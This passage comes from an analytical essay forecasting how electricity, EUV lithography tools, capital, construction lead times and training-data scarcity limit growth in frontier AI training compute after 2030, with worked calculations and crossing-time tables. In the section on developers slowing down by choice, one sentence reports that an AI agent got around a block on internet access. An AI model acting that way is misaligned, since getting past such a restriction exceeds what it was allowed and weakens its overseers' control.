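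### Lithography

That machine is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029, and calculates that they cap output at about 200 GW of AI chips a year by 2030. The table shows his calculation, which uses Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip.

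| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Advanced (3-nanometer) wafers for 1 GW of Rubin chips | 55,000 |
| EUV passes on each of those wafers | 20 |
| EUV passes for the advanced wafers | 1.1 million |
| EUV passes for the other wafers, mostly memory | about 0.9 million |
| Passes one tool makes in a year, at 75 an hour for 90% of the time | about 590,000 |
| Tools needed to make 1 GW of chips a year | 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 |
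| Tools in service in 2030 | about 700 |
| Yearly output if every tool worked for AI | 200 GW |

Patel's arithmetic is sound. The 250 to 300 tools already installed, plus ASML's expected sales, which rise from 70 in 2026 to about 100 in 2030, add up to between 680 and 730, close to Patel's 700. Some of the 2030 tools will arrive late in the year, and each takes months to reassemble and test, so 180 or 190 GW would be a more accurate estimate for that year. A larger correction is needed because phones, computers and servers also use advanced chips, so AI will not get every tool. If AI gets half the tools, the cap is about 100 GW a year.

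Even 100 GW is far above current output. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts the world's AI data-center capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, and Patel thinks the supply of tools would allow it. That supply becomes a problem when several companies want as much.

Patel's interviewer objected that such predictions have a poor record. Packaging and then power were each supposed to stop AI's growth, and companies found ways around both. The interviewer suggested going back to older factories, which can make chips without EUV. Patel replied that old chips lag by more than their raw arithmetic speed suggests, because modern models run across hundreds of chips and the links between them matter as much. He gave the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which run some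 models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips. But he noted that both generations come from the same manufacturing process. Better design and networking must therefore account for most of that gap, and chips from older factories could use some of those improvements. Patel accepts that companies may return to old factories if compute becomes valuable enough.

3D DRAM, a new kind of memory that stacks cells vertically, could also help by producing far more bits per EUV pass. Memory makers hope to have it by the end of this decade or early in the next. If it eliminated all the EUV passes that memory needs, each EUV tool could support at most about 1.8 times as many gigawatts of AI chips. This would be a one-time gain, and factories would need extensive retooling first.

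Customers could afford to pay ASML much more for its tools, since three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion and support a gigawatt of data center capacity worth about $50 billion. But Patel says ASML can't easily build more because the tool depends on thousands of specialized suppliers. Carl Zeiss, for example, probably has fewer than a thousand people making the mirrors, and nobody can train more of them quickly. He also says that ASML and its suppliers have never tried to expand fast, because they don't believe the demand forecasts. The shortage of skills is a good reason to trust the figure for 2030. But the companies could come to believe the forecasts after a few years of huge orders, so the same cap is much less certain for 2035. China may also add to the supply. Patel expects it to have working EUV tools by 2030, but not in large numbers.

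If ASML keeps selling about 100 EUV tools a year, the installed base would grow only 14% in the first year after 2030. With gains in computation per watt, yearly output of AI compute would grow 1.5- to 1.7-fold. Patel expects the tools' capabilities to more than double between about 2020 and 2028, and if throughput improves at a similar pace, the upper figure would rise to about 1.9. These estimates assume that AI's share of the tools has stopped growing and that future chips need as many EUV passes per gigawatt as Rubin does.

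Europe 2031 gets a similar result. It forecasts that growth in the world's AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, will slow from 3.4-fold a year historically and 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV tools. With the same efficiency gains, compute would grow 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year. The agreement adds little confidence because the forecast takes its number of tools from Patel. It puts total capacity at about 370 GW in 2031. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had earlier expected 435 GW by 2030, while Epoch and EPRI had called more than 100 GW plausible by then, so even the total for 2030 is uncertain by a factor of several.

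### Longer training runs

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because other developers find better algorithms and buy better chips while a run is under way. A developer who started later could use both and might have a better model by the time the first run finished.

A simple model gives the best length. Suppose that algorithms and hardware together improve at a continuous rate *r*, and that a run must use the methods and chips of its first day. For a fixed finishing date, a run of *L* years then has effective compute proportional to

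$$L\,e^{-rL}$$

because a longer run has more time but starts with older technology. This is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve three-fold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys 1.35-fold. That makes *r* = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's own median is also 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. On the current trend of 1.4-fold lengthening a year, the largest language models would reach this limit in about 2027.

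Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year, which training runs would reach in about 2029. Its overview gives a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036 for that date, while its detailed analysis gives a much narrower one of February 2028 to November 2030. The wider interval seems safer because it is hard to predict how long developers will be willing to wait. If they accepted three-year runs, the date would be delayed only to about 2031.

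Epoch estimates that frontier training compute would have grown 3.2-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3), instead of 4.8-fold, if run length had been held at one year. It also estimates that the computing power of the training hardware grew only 2.4-fold a year. The 3.2-fold and 2.4-fold figures measure nearly the same thing, and the difference probably comes from the small sample (19 models) and from changes in how fully developers used their chips. The lower figure is supported by *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the performance of leading AI clusters doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year.

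Slower progress would make longer training runs worthwhile. If algorithms improved only two-fold a year, the best run length in the simple model would rise from 8.6 months to about 12. This one-time 1.4-fold increase would equal one more year of the old trend in run length.

Developers could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster, and spreading runs over several sites makes that easier. But they would then have to buy chips faster than the world makes them.

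### Labs' share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit Epoch AI defines by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform compared with Nvidia's H100. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, but installation takes time, so between 12 and 16 million were probably running.

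OpenAI's computing power grew about four-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock tripled in 2025. A lab that outgrows the total gains share each year by the ratio of the two growth rates. If a share *s* grows *a*-fold a year while the world's stock grows *b*-fold, then after *t* years it is

$$s \times (a/b)^t$$

In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows four-fold a year while the world's grows three-fold. At those rates, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as world production, however large their budgets.

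Growth in the world's stock of computing capacity has slowed since then, which leaves AI companies less time to keep outgrowing it. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the stock had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing four-fold a year, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in just over three years, by early 2029. According to Epoch AI, the supply of new chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly six-fold in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin chips arrive in volume.

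A lab can also shift compute toward one big training run. Epoch and EPRI estimate that AI power is now split roughly equally among training, experiments and serving customers. Raising training's share from a third to 80%, which Epoch thinks is possible at the start of a large run, would multiply the run's compute by 2.4. That equals about seven months of growth at four- to five-fold a year. The shift would be expensive for labs that earn their revenue by serving customers.

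When growth in chip output slows, growth in the total stock of chips takes a few years to slow as much, because each year's additions are still large compared with the existing stock. If the stock and the yearly additions both grow 2.5-fold a year, and growth in the additions then drops to 1.6-fold, the stock would grow 2.0-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. A slowdown in chip production in 2029 would therefore not fully affect training until the early 2030s.

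### The range after 2030

The table shows how fast each limit allows frontier training compute to grow after 2030, assuming training runs have stopped getting longer. The figures for electricity and lithography also assume that AI's share of the supply has stopped rising.

| Limit | Growth allowed a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.5× to 2.2× | Power capacity grows 10 to 47% a year |
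| Lithography | 1.5× to 1.9× | ASML sells about 100 tools a year |
| Run length alone | 2.4× to 3.2× | Labs keep adding training hardware at the past rate |
| Labs' share of world compute | growth of the world's stock, now 2.6× | Labs have no more room to raise their share |

These limits would let training compute grow by about 1.5-fold to a little over three-fold a year, a range that includes two-fold growth. A lab's place in that range depends mostly on how much of the world's compute it already uses. If chip output grew 1.5- to 1.9-fold a year and the leading labs could still outgrow the rest of the market by a third to a half each year, they could raise their training compute 2.0- to 2.9-fold. Once their share of compute stopped rising, their growth would slow to 1.5- to 1.9-fold, making two-fold slightly optimistic. Four- to five-fold growth after 2030 would require all of these limits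 to ease at once.

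## Limits from capital and construction time

Power and chip supply may let training compute grow two- or even three-fold a year after 2030, but that growth also needs funding. Better chips let a dollar buy about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year. The rest of the growth has to come from higher spending, which can't keep multiplying in a world economy that grows by a few percent a year.

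### The cost of staying on trend

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.5-fold a year. On current trends, the cluster for the largest run of 2030 would cost around $200 billion. If the hardware lasts six years, a two-month run would use up only about $6 billion of its value, but the developer, or the company that rents it the cluster, has to put up the full $200 billion before training starts. If the price of the largest cluster then kept rising 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $20 trillion in 2035, more than a sixth of world output in 2026.

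Leading AI developers' revenue might keep pace with their compute spending until 2030. Epoch AI found that it had been growing two- to three-fold a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by then. Growth was faster in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May, and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Even so, the labs need outside money. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about twice its annualized revenue in February.

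Much of the outside money comes through the biggest cloud companies, or *hyperscalers*, which build data centers and rent them out. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. These totals leave out other companies' investment and include some spending that isn't for AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts for both and forecasts $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, or 0.9% of world output, rising to 1.3% in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028.

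As a group, the hyperscalers can no longer pay for this out of operating cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the same four companies and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, while their operating cash flow had grown 23%. It projected that spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter, and it did. The five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operating cash flow, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

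All five are still profitable, since accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its life, but they now depend on lenders and shareholders for further growth. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to sell $85 billion of shares and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors are uneasy. The same article reports that the four largest spenders lost $900 billion of market value after announcing their third-quarter results. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months.

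### How long spending can keep growing

Suppose AI investment keeps growing 70% a year from Goldman Sachs' figure of $1 trillion, and world output grows 5% a year in money terms.

| Year | AI investment | World output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | $111 trillion | 0.9% |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | $117 trillion | 1.5% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | $122 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | $129 trillion | 3.8% |
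| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | $135 trillion | 6.2% |

Goldman Sachs says that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5% of GDP. Taking 5% of world output as the ceiling, the number of years *t* until AI investment reaches it is given by

$$0.9\% \times \left(\frac{1.70}{1.05}\right)^t = 5\%$$

which makes *t* about 3.6. Spending could therefore grow at its recent rate until shortly before 2030.

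The 5% ceiling is a guess based on history, and spending might stop well below it or go beyond it. Slok (2026) notes in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that American telecom investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and housing investment reached 6.6% in 2005. The world may also be less willing than a single rich country to invest in one technology. But spending grows so fast that doubling the ceiling to 10% would delay the date it is reached by less than a year and a half. Only much faster economic growth would make a large difference, and Epoch AI thinks frontier compute could keep growing four-fold a year only if AI itself caused such growth.

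Once AI investment reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If spending rises 5% a year and computing power per dollar improves 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, the amount of computing power bought grows 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar result, projecting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that about six years' worth of recent scaling would take 20 to 25 years. If compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, that would mean 1.5- to 1.7-fold annual growth afterwards.

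Better chips alone therefore cannot deliver two-fold growth. If labs could not take a larger share of the world's compute, investment would have to rise by about a third to a half every year. Whether that is possible after 2030 depends on how much companies spend before then. On the path in the table, AI investment would already have passed the ceiling of 5% of world output. If it were still 1.4% in 2030, as Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2028, investors could fund two-fold growth for another three to five years before reaching the ceiling.

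Stock analysts expect something like the slower path. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their average forecast of capital spending at about $1.1 trillion in 2027, with almost no growth from then to 2030. I would not rely on the forecast of flat spending, since analysts have been badly wrong about much shorter periods. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

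Capital may become a limit at about the same scale as chipmaking tools. Half of the world's EUV tools could support 100 GW a year by 2030. At about $50 billion a gigawatt, that would cost about $5 trillion a year, or 3.7% of world output in the example. Removing the limit on tools would therefore not allow much more growth unless investors were also willing to spend well over 5% of world output.

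### Longer lead times

Edelman and Ho argue in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that investment could slow long before it reached any such ceiling. Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, and the hardware would cost at least a thousand times as much. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to expand in stages, perhaps ten-fold at a time, checking the revenue from each stage before paying for the next.

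How long investors wait for that revenue depends on the *lead time*, the delay between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Bigger projects have longer lead times because a lab can rent a few thousand existing chips, but a gigawatt data center has to be built, and eventually so do the factories that make its chips.

| What limits the lab | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
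| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Spending rises by four orders of magnitude from the top of the table to the bottom, and lead time rises by four to five years. This gives Edelman and Ho's rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

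Edelman and Ho apply the rule to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. That stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, fast enough to reach $1 trillion around 2030. They estimate that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster until around 2035.

A five-year delay is possible if each expansion has to wait for the one before, because the delays then accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 OOMs, which by itself should add less than two years to the lead time. But if OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at a time, the first expansion takes a year, and each one after that takes about four months longer than the last, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over nine years, close to Edelman and Ho's date. If it expanded ten-fold at a time, the same rule would put the $1 trillion cluster between 2032 and 2034. The delay depends heavily on how often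 investors stop to check their returns, and there is little evidence about that.

Edelman and Ho's date implies growth close to the two-fold scenario. Spending that rises from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years grows 1.5-fold a year on average. If chips also improve 1.3- to 1.5-fold per dollar each year, computing power would grow an average of 2.0- to 2.3-fold a year, faster at first and slower by the 2030s. The estimate covers all of a lab's compute. Edelman and Ho think labs could keep increasing training compute five-fold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total.

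Edelman and Ho list several reasons why the effect might be weaker. Investors may not need to wait for a product if better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, let them predict its revenue. Builders can work faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and they can apply for permits before the funding arrives. A government could also spend heavily to speed up the process, and robots might one day do some of the construction. Edelman and Ho concede that each tenfold increase might add only four months to the lead time "instead of 8 months", though the rest of the article says about a year, not eight months. They also leave out some possible bottlenecks, such as training enough workers, that would make the slowdown worse. They are confident about the direction of the effect but much less so about its size.

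### The forecast a year later

So far, spending has accelerated. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025. The 2.2-fold trend would have taken that to about $35 billion in 2026, but the company planned to spend $50 billion. It also expected its data-center capacity to grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than the three-fold annual growth from 2023 to 2025.

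SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans an even steeper increase, investing $278 billion in its Colossus data centers in 2027 after a total of $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The 2027 figure alone exceeds what Epoch AI expected the largest cluster of 2030 to cost, though so far it is only a plan announced to shareholders.

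Lenders have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho assumed. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding it. Investors committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. In the largest deal, they agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go toward repaying the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit, if those payments stop.

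The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, and it pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. So most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom as well as on Anthropic. Google similarly backs the rent on five data centers, for which developers have borrowed another $15.2 billion. Suppliers can guarantee only so much debt, and each deal adds to what they would owe if AI revenue disappointed. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. That seems right to me, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s, when the sums would be tens of times larger.

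The evidence on construction is mixed. Data centers in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Edelman and Ho assumed roughly this, and expected Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to open in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's list of planned sites now shows Hyperion operating in January 2028, although Fitzgerald reports that Meta will start paying rent on its Louisiana project only in 2029. The same list shows no site overtaking Colossus 2 between July 2026 and October 2027, a long gap by recent standards. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity.

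None of this tests the most important part of the argument. The capacity that opened in 2026 came mostly from projects costing tens of billions of dollars or less, and the labs could also rent data centers that others had already built. Anthropic, for example, took over all of Colossus 1. New chip factories, which have lead times of four to five years, matter only at the next scale up. I would therefore give Edelman and Ho's predicted slowdown less weight for the next few years but keep it in the forecast for the early 2030s.

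Developers may also slow down by choice. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August 2026. In September, after an agent got around a block on internet access, it said it would pause other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. A pause of a few weeks delays the compute trend by the same amount without changing its growth rate. An industry-wide agreement on pace, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September, could lower that rate.

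## Limits from training data

Training data limits how much a developer gains from the compute that electricity, chips and capital make available. A shortage of data could lengthen a crossing in two ways. If developers expect a larger run to produce only a slightly better model, they have less reason to pay for one, which lowers the growth rate of compute, *g* in the crossing-time formula. And if each extra OOM of compute adds less skill than the one before, getting from average to expert takes more OOMs, which raises the compute width *W*.

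### Why more compute needs more text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its *loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which developers widely use to plan training runs. It gives the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens as

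$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss from the part of language that no model could predict. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Researchers fit the remaining constants to experiments. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a bigger model and more text. As compute increases, loss is lowest when model size and the amount of text grow in proportion, as tickybob also assumed, so each grows roughly with the square root of compute.

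If the text runs out, the third term stops shrinking, and extra compute can only make the model larger or repeat the same text. The table shows how the gains from a larger model then fade. It assumes that the two terms are equal when the text runs out and that halving the avoidable loss normally takes about 90 times the compute, as in Fogelson and colleagues' calculation.

| Compute added since the text ran out | Avoidable loss left if text keeps growing | Avoidable loss left if text is fixed | Cut from the latest OOM, fixed text |
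|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 OOMs | 49% | 62% | 17% |
| 3 OOMs | 35% | 56% | 10% |

With enough text, each OOM of compute would cut the remaining loss by 30%. After the text runs out, the first OOM is nearly as useful as that, the second a little over half as useful, and the third only a third as useful. Loss is not the same as skill, but the pattern suggests that the benefit of more compute would shrink gradually rather than suddenly disappear.

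### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of how much text is on the indexed web, with revised figures for 2024. It multiplies the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page to get around 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion. Adding closed platforms and private messages brings the total to about 3,100 trillion, but using those would violate people's privacy, and no single company has them all.

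Villalobos and colleagues assume that only 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, and that training on it several times has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. These two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so a training run would use up the stock in about 2028, though it could happen any time from 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5×10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4. Hiring writers would not help much, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

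Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of scaling reached a similar figure with a shorter calculation. The indexed web had about 30 times as much text as the largest known dataset. Training a model with 30 times the parameters on 30 times the text takes 900 times the compute, or up to 8×10²⁸ FLOP. The agreement adds little evidence for the figure, since most of the people who made the first estimate also worked at Epoch.

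Slower compute growth would ease the shortage of training text but not end it. If compute grows five-fold a year, the text needed grows 2.2-fold a year. If compute only doubles each year, the text needed still grows 1.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by 0 to 10% a year.

### The case for an earlier shortage

The forum essay on slower compute growth after 2028 also argues that text will run out much sooner than these estimates imply. Its argument concerns *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many small networks and send each token through only a few of them. These models do more with a given amount of compute but need more text. If one parameter in 32 is active at a time, the best run uses about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token. Meta found that about 40 tokens per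 parameter was best for its dense Llama 3, so the essay takes 240 for a sparse model. Then

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{240}{6}\,C}$$

where *C* is training compute. A run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP, which the five-fold trend would reach in late 2026, needs 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5×10²⁸ needs 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed when the essay appeared in 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion.

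Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, and the essay cites a 2023 experiment in which five passes over a text were nearly as good as one pass over five times as much. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse and dense models with up to a billion active parameters. Repetition did little harm to dense models up to about eight passes, but sparse models began to get worse at four. By 32 passes, the sparse models were worse than dense models trained with the same compute. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the damage, but no method fully matched fresh text.

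*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports the opposite, that sparse training lets data be repeated more times before repetition stops helping. The results may differ because Jha and colleagues gave their sparse and dense models the same number of active parameters, which made the sparse ones much larger in total. They found that overfitting depends on total size, so a sparse model that is no larger in total than a dense one might not have the problem.

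Lovelace and colleagues found that larger dense models also suffer sooner from repeated data, and that each extra pass does more damage than the last. Beyond a certain compute budget, training a larger model for fewer passes works better. With 500 million tokens and 2×10¹⁹ FLOP, for example, a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes beat one with 700 million parameters and ten passes. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, cut the damage by about 70%. All these models are tiny by current standards, so nobody knows how many passes a frontier model could tolerate.

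One reply to the essay was that the largest datasets may already be repetitive. For example, twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation can use different words but teach the same physics. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It compared 190 million educational web pages and found that near-duplicates became much more common than expected once a collection passed about ten million documents. More capable models also learned nearly the same thing from a page and its translation, whereas weaker models learned from them as if they were unrelated. The same dataset is therefore effectively smaller for a more capable model.

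Another participant in the discussion answered that repetitive text still helps, because it contains more examples of rare facts that the model has not yet mastered. But developers presumably use their best text first, and scaling laws assume that new text is as good as the old. One strict filter that Jha and colleagues tested keeps 2.4% of a 280-trillion-token crawl, or about 7 trillion tokens. In their small models, one pass over unfiltered text was better than 32 passes over filtered text, so poor text still helps. Another point in the discussion was that people learn from far less text than any of these models, so a better learning method could make the shortage irrelevant, though nobody can say when one will be found.

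### Synthetic text

Since 2024, developers have relied less on finding new human text and more on generating text with models. Often a model rewrites existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained each model on only 5 billion tokens of web text, plus rewrites by another model of the same size trained on the same text. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, a mix of originals and rewrites beat repeating the originals. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest compute budget to 71% at the largest.

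In a second experiment, with plentiful text, a model trained with about a tenth of its rewriter's compute predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, though slightly worse on average. This is encouraging for developers who have no better model to learn from. But the run used only 10²² FLOP, about one fifty-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Roberts and colleagues also cite another study in which the gains from synthetic mathematics text leveled off at about 300 billion tokens. Kazdan and colleagues found that near-duplicates multiplied ten times sooner in a synthetic collection than in the web pages, which casts doubt on whether rewriting can continue for several OOMs.

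Generating text also takes compute. Roberts and colleagues calculate that having a model of the same size rewrite a token takes two-thirds as much compute as training on it. Epoch AI considered a harder case, in which a lab wants to train a model with ten times more compute than was used to train the model generating the data. The older model would have to reason at length to produce good enough text, using about ten times as much compute per answer. Generating the data would then take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. Epoch called this very speculative.

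### Images and video

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and guessed that each image or second of video is worth about 22 tokens of text. That adds about 400 trillion tokens, nearly doubling the stock of text. Epoch concluded that training runs could be ten times as large as with text alone, but doubling the stock supports only about four times the compute. With generous assumptions about quality, repetition and tokens per image, its full range for text and other media runs from 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP, which is too wide to be very useful as a limit.

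It is also uncertain how much training on video improves a model's skill at law or programming. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes that models lag behind people on visual questions, even ones simpler than the text questions that models answer well. It predicts that labs will use much more multimodal data in the near term but leaves open whether they will continue to do so after that.

### Learning from checkable tasks

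Reinforcement learning needs much less human text because the model produces its own practice material. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a computer can run millions of programs against tests or verify millions of formal proofs.

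The forum essay argued that reinforcement learning may not create new abilities. It cited an experiment in which models with and without reinforcement learning made many attempts at the same problems. The models with it did better when given a few attempts, but the models without it overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the models more reliable at finding answers already within their reach. One reader objected that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, still improved from 86.6% to 88.9% when its attempts rose from 1,024 to 8,192, but this doesn't settle the question without a comparison to the model before reinforcement learning. Another suggested that labs could train a new model on the successful answers and repeat the process, so that each model begins where the last one ended.

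The experiment used at most 450 training steps, so it is weak evidence about larger runs. OpenAI's progress from o1-preview to o3 shows that, as the company added compute, reinforcement learning kept working in contest programming and mathematics, the subjects where answers are easiest to check.

### Fields with few records or no automatic check

Lovelace and colleagues name mathematics, code and languages with little written text as areas where training data is especially scarce. Automatic checking can make up for much of the shortage in mathematics and code, but there is no similar test of essay quality in a language with few speakers. A model can act as the judge, but Epoch AI warns that if its judgments are imperfect, data quality may stop improving however much compute the lab uses.

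When a field has little training data, plentiful text on a related subject can help. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites research in which good text in one language partly made up for a shortage of text in another. Jha and colleagues found that mixing fresh web text with repeated academic papers reduced the harm from repetition. Web text did not reduce this harm for computer code, which resembles web text less. According to Epoch AI, specialist data matters most when learning from other data does not carry over and collecting the specialist data takes special skills or equipment. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on databases of structures measured in experiments. Fields that lack both good records and quick ways to check answers are likely to be among the last that AI masters.

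A simple example shows how much this could matter. At Redwood Research's rate of 1.2 standard deviations of skill per OOM, going from an AI company's median researcher to its few best, a gap of 3 standard deviations, takes 2.5 OOMs. If scarce data halved the rate to 0.6, the same gap would take 5 OOMs. With compute still growing five-fold a year, or 0.70 OOMs, the crossing times would be

$$\frac{3}{1.2 \times 0.70} \approx 3.6 \text{ years} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3}{0.6 \times 0.70} \approx 7.2 \text{ years}$$

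In this scenario, a shortage of training data makes the crossing take twice as long, even though compute grows as fast as before. If the shortage began halfway through, only the second half would take longer, and the total would be 5.4 years. If the shortage lasted for the whole crossing and compute growth also fell to two-fold, the two effects would multiply, and the crossing would take 4.6 times as long as the original.

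If synthetic data were a perfect substitute but required twice the compute, as Epoch puts it, the effect would be far smaller. Doubling the compute requirement adds 0.3 OOMs once, a delay of about five months if compute grows five-fold a year, or a year if it grows two-fold. Programming and mathematics are probably closer to this case. A halved rate is more plausible in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

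## Crossing times recalculated for two-fold growth

Limits on power, chips and money make two-fold annual growth in training compute plausible after 2030. The formula $T = W/\log_{10} g$ gives the crossing time *T* for a compute width *W* and a yearly growth factor *g*. The table below applies it to three widths that cover most of the disagreement about the human range. It counts only training compute and holds algorithms fixed, so real crossings should be shorter if algorithms keep improving. The crossing times in this and later tables are new calculations unless the text credits a source.

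| Yearly growth of compute | 1.5 OOMs (median human to ablest of ten billion) | 2.5 OOMs (AI company's median researcher to its few best) | 4.2 OOMs (median of a profession of two million to its best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.1 years | 3.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 4× | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 7.0 years |
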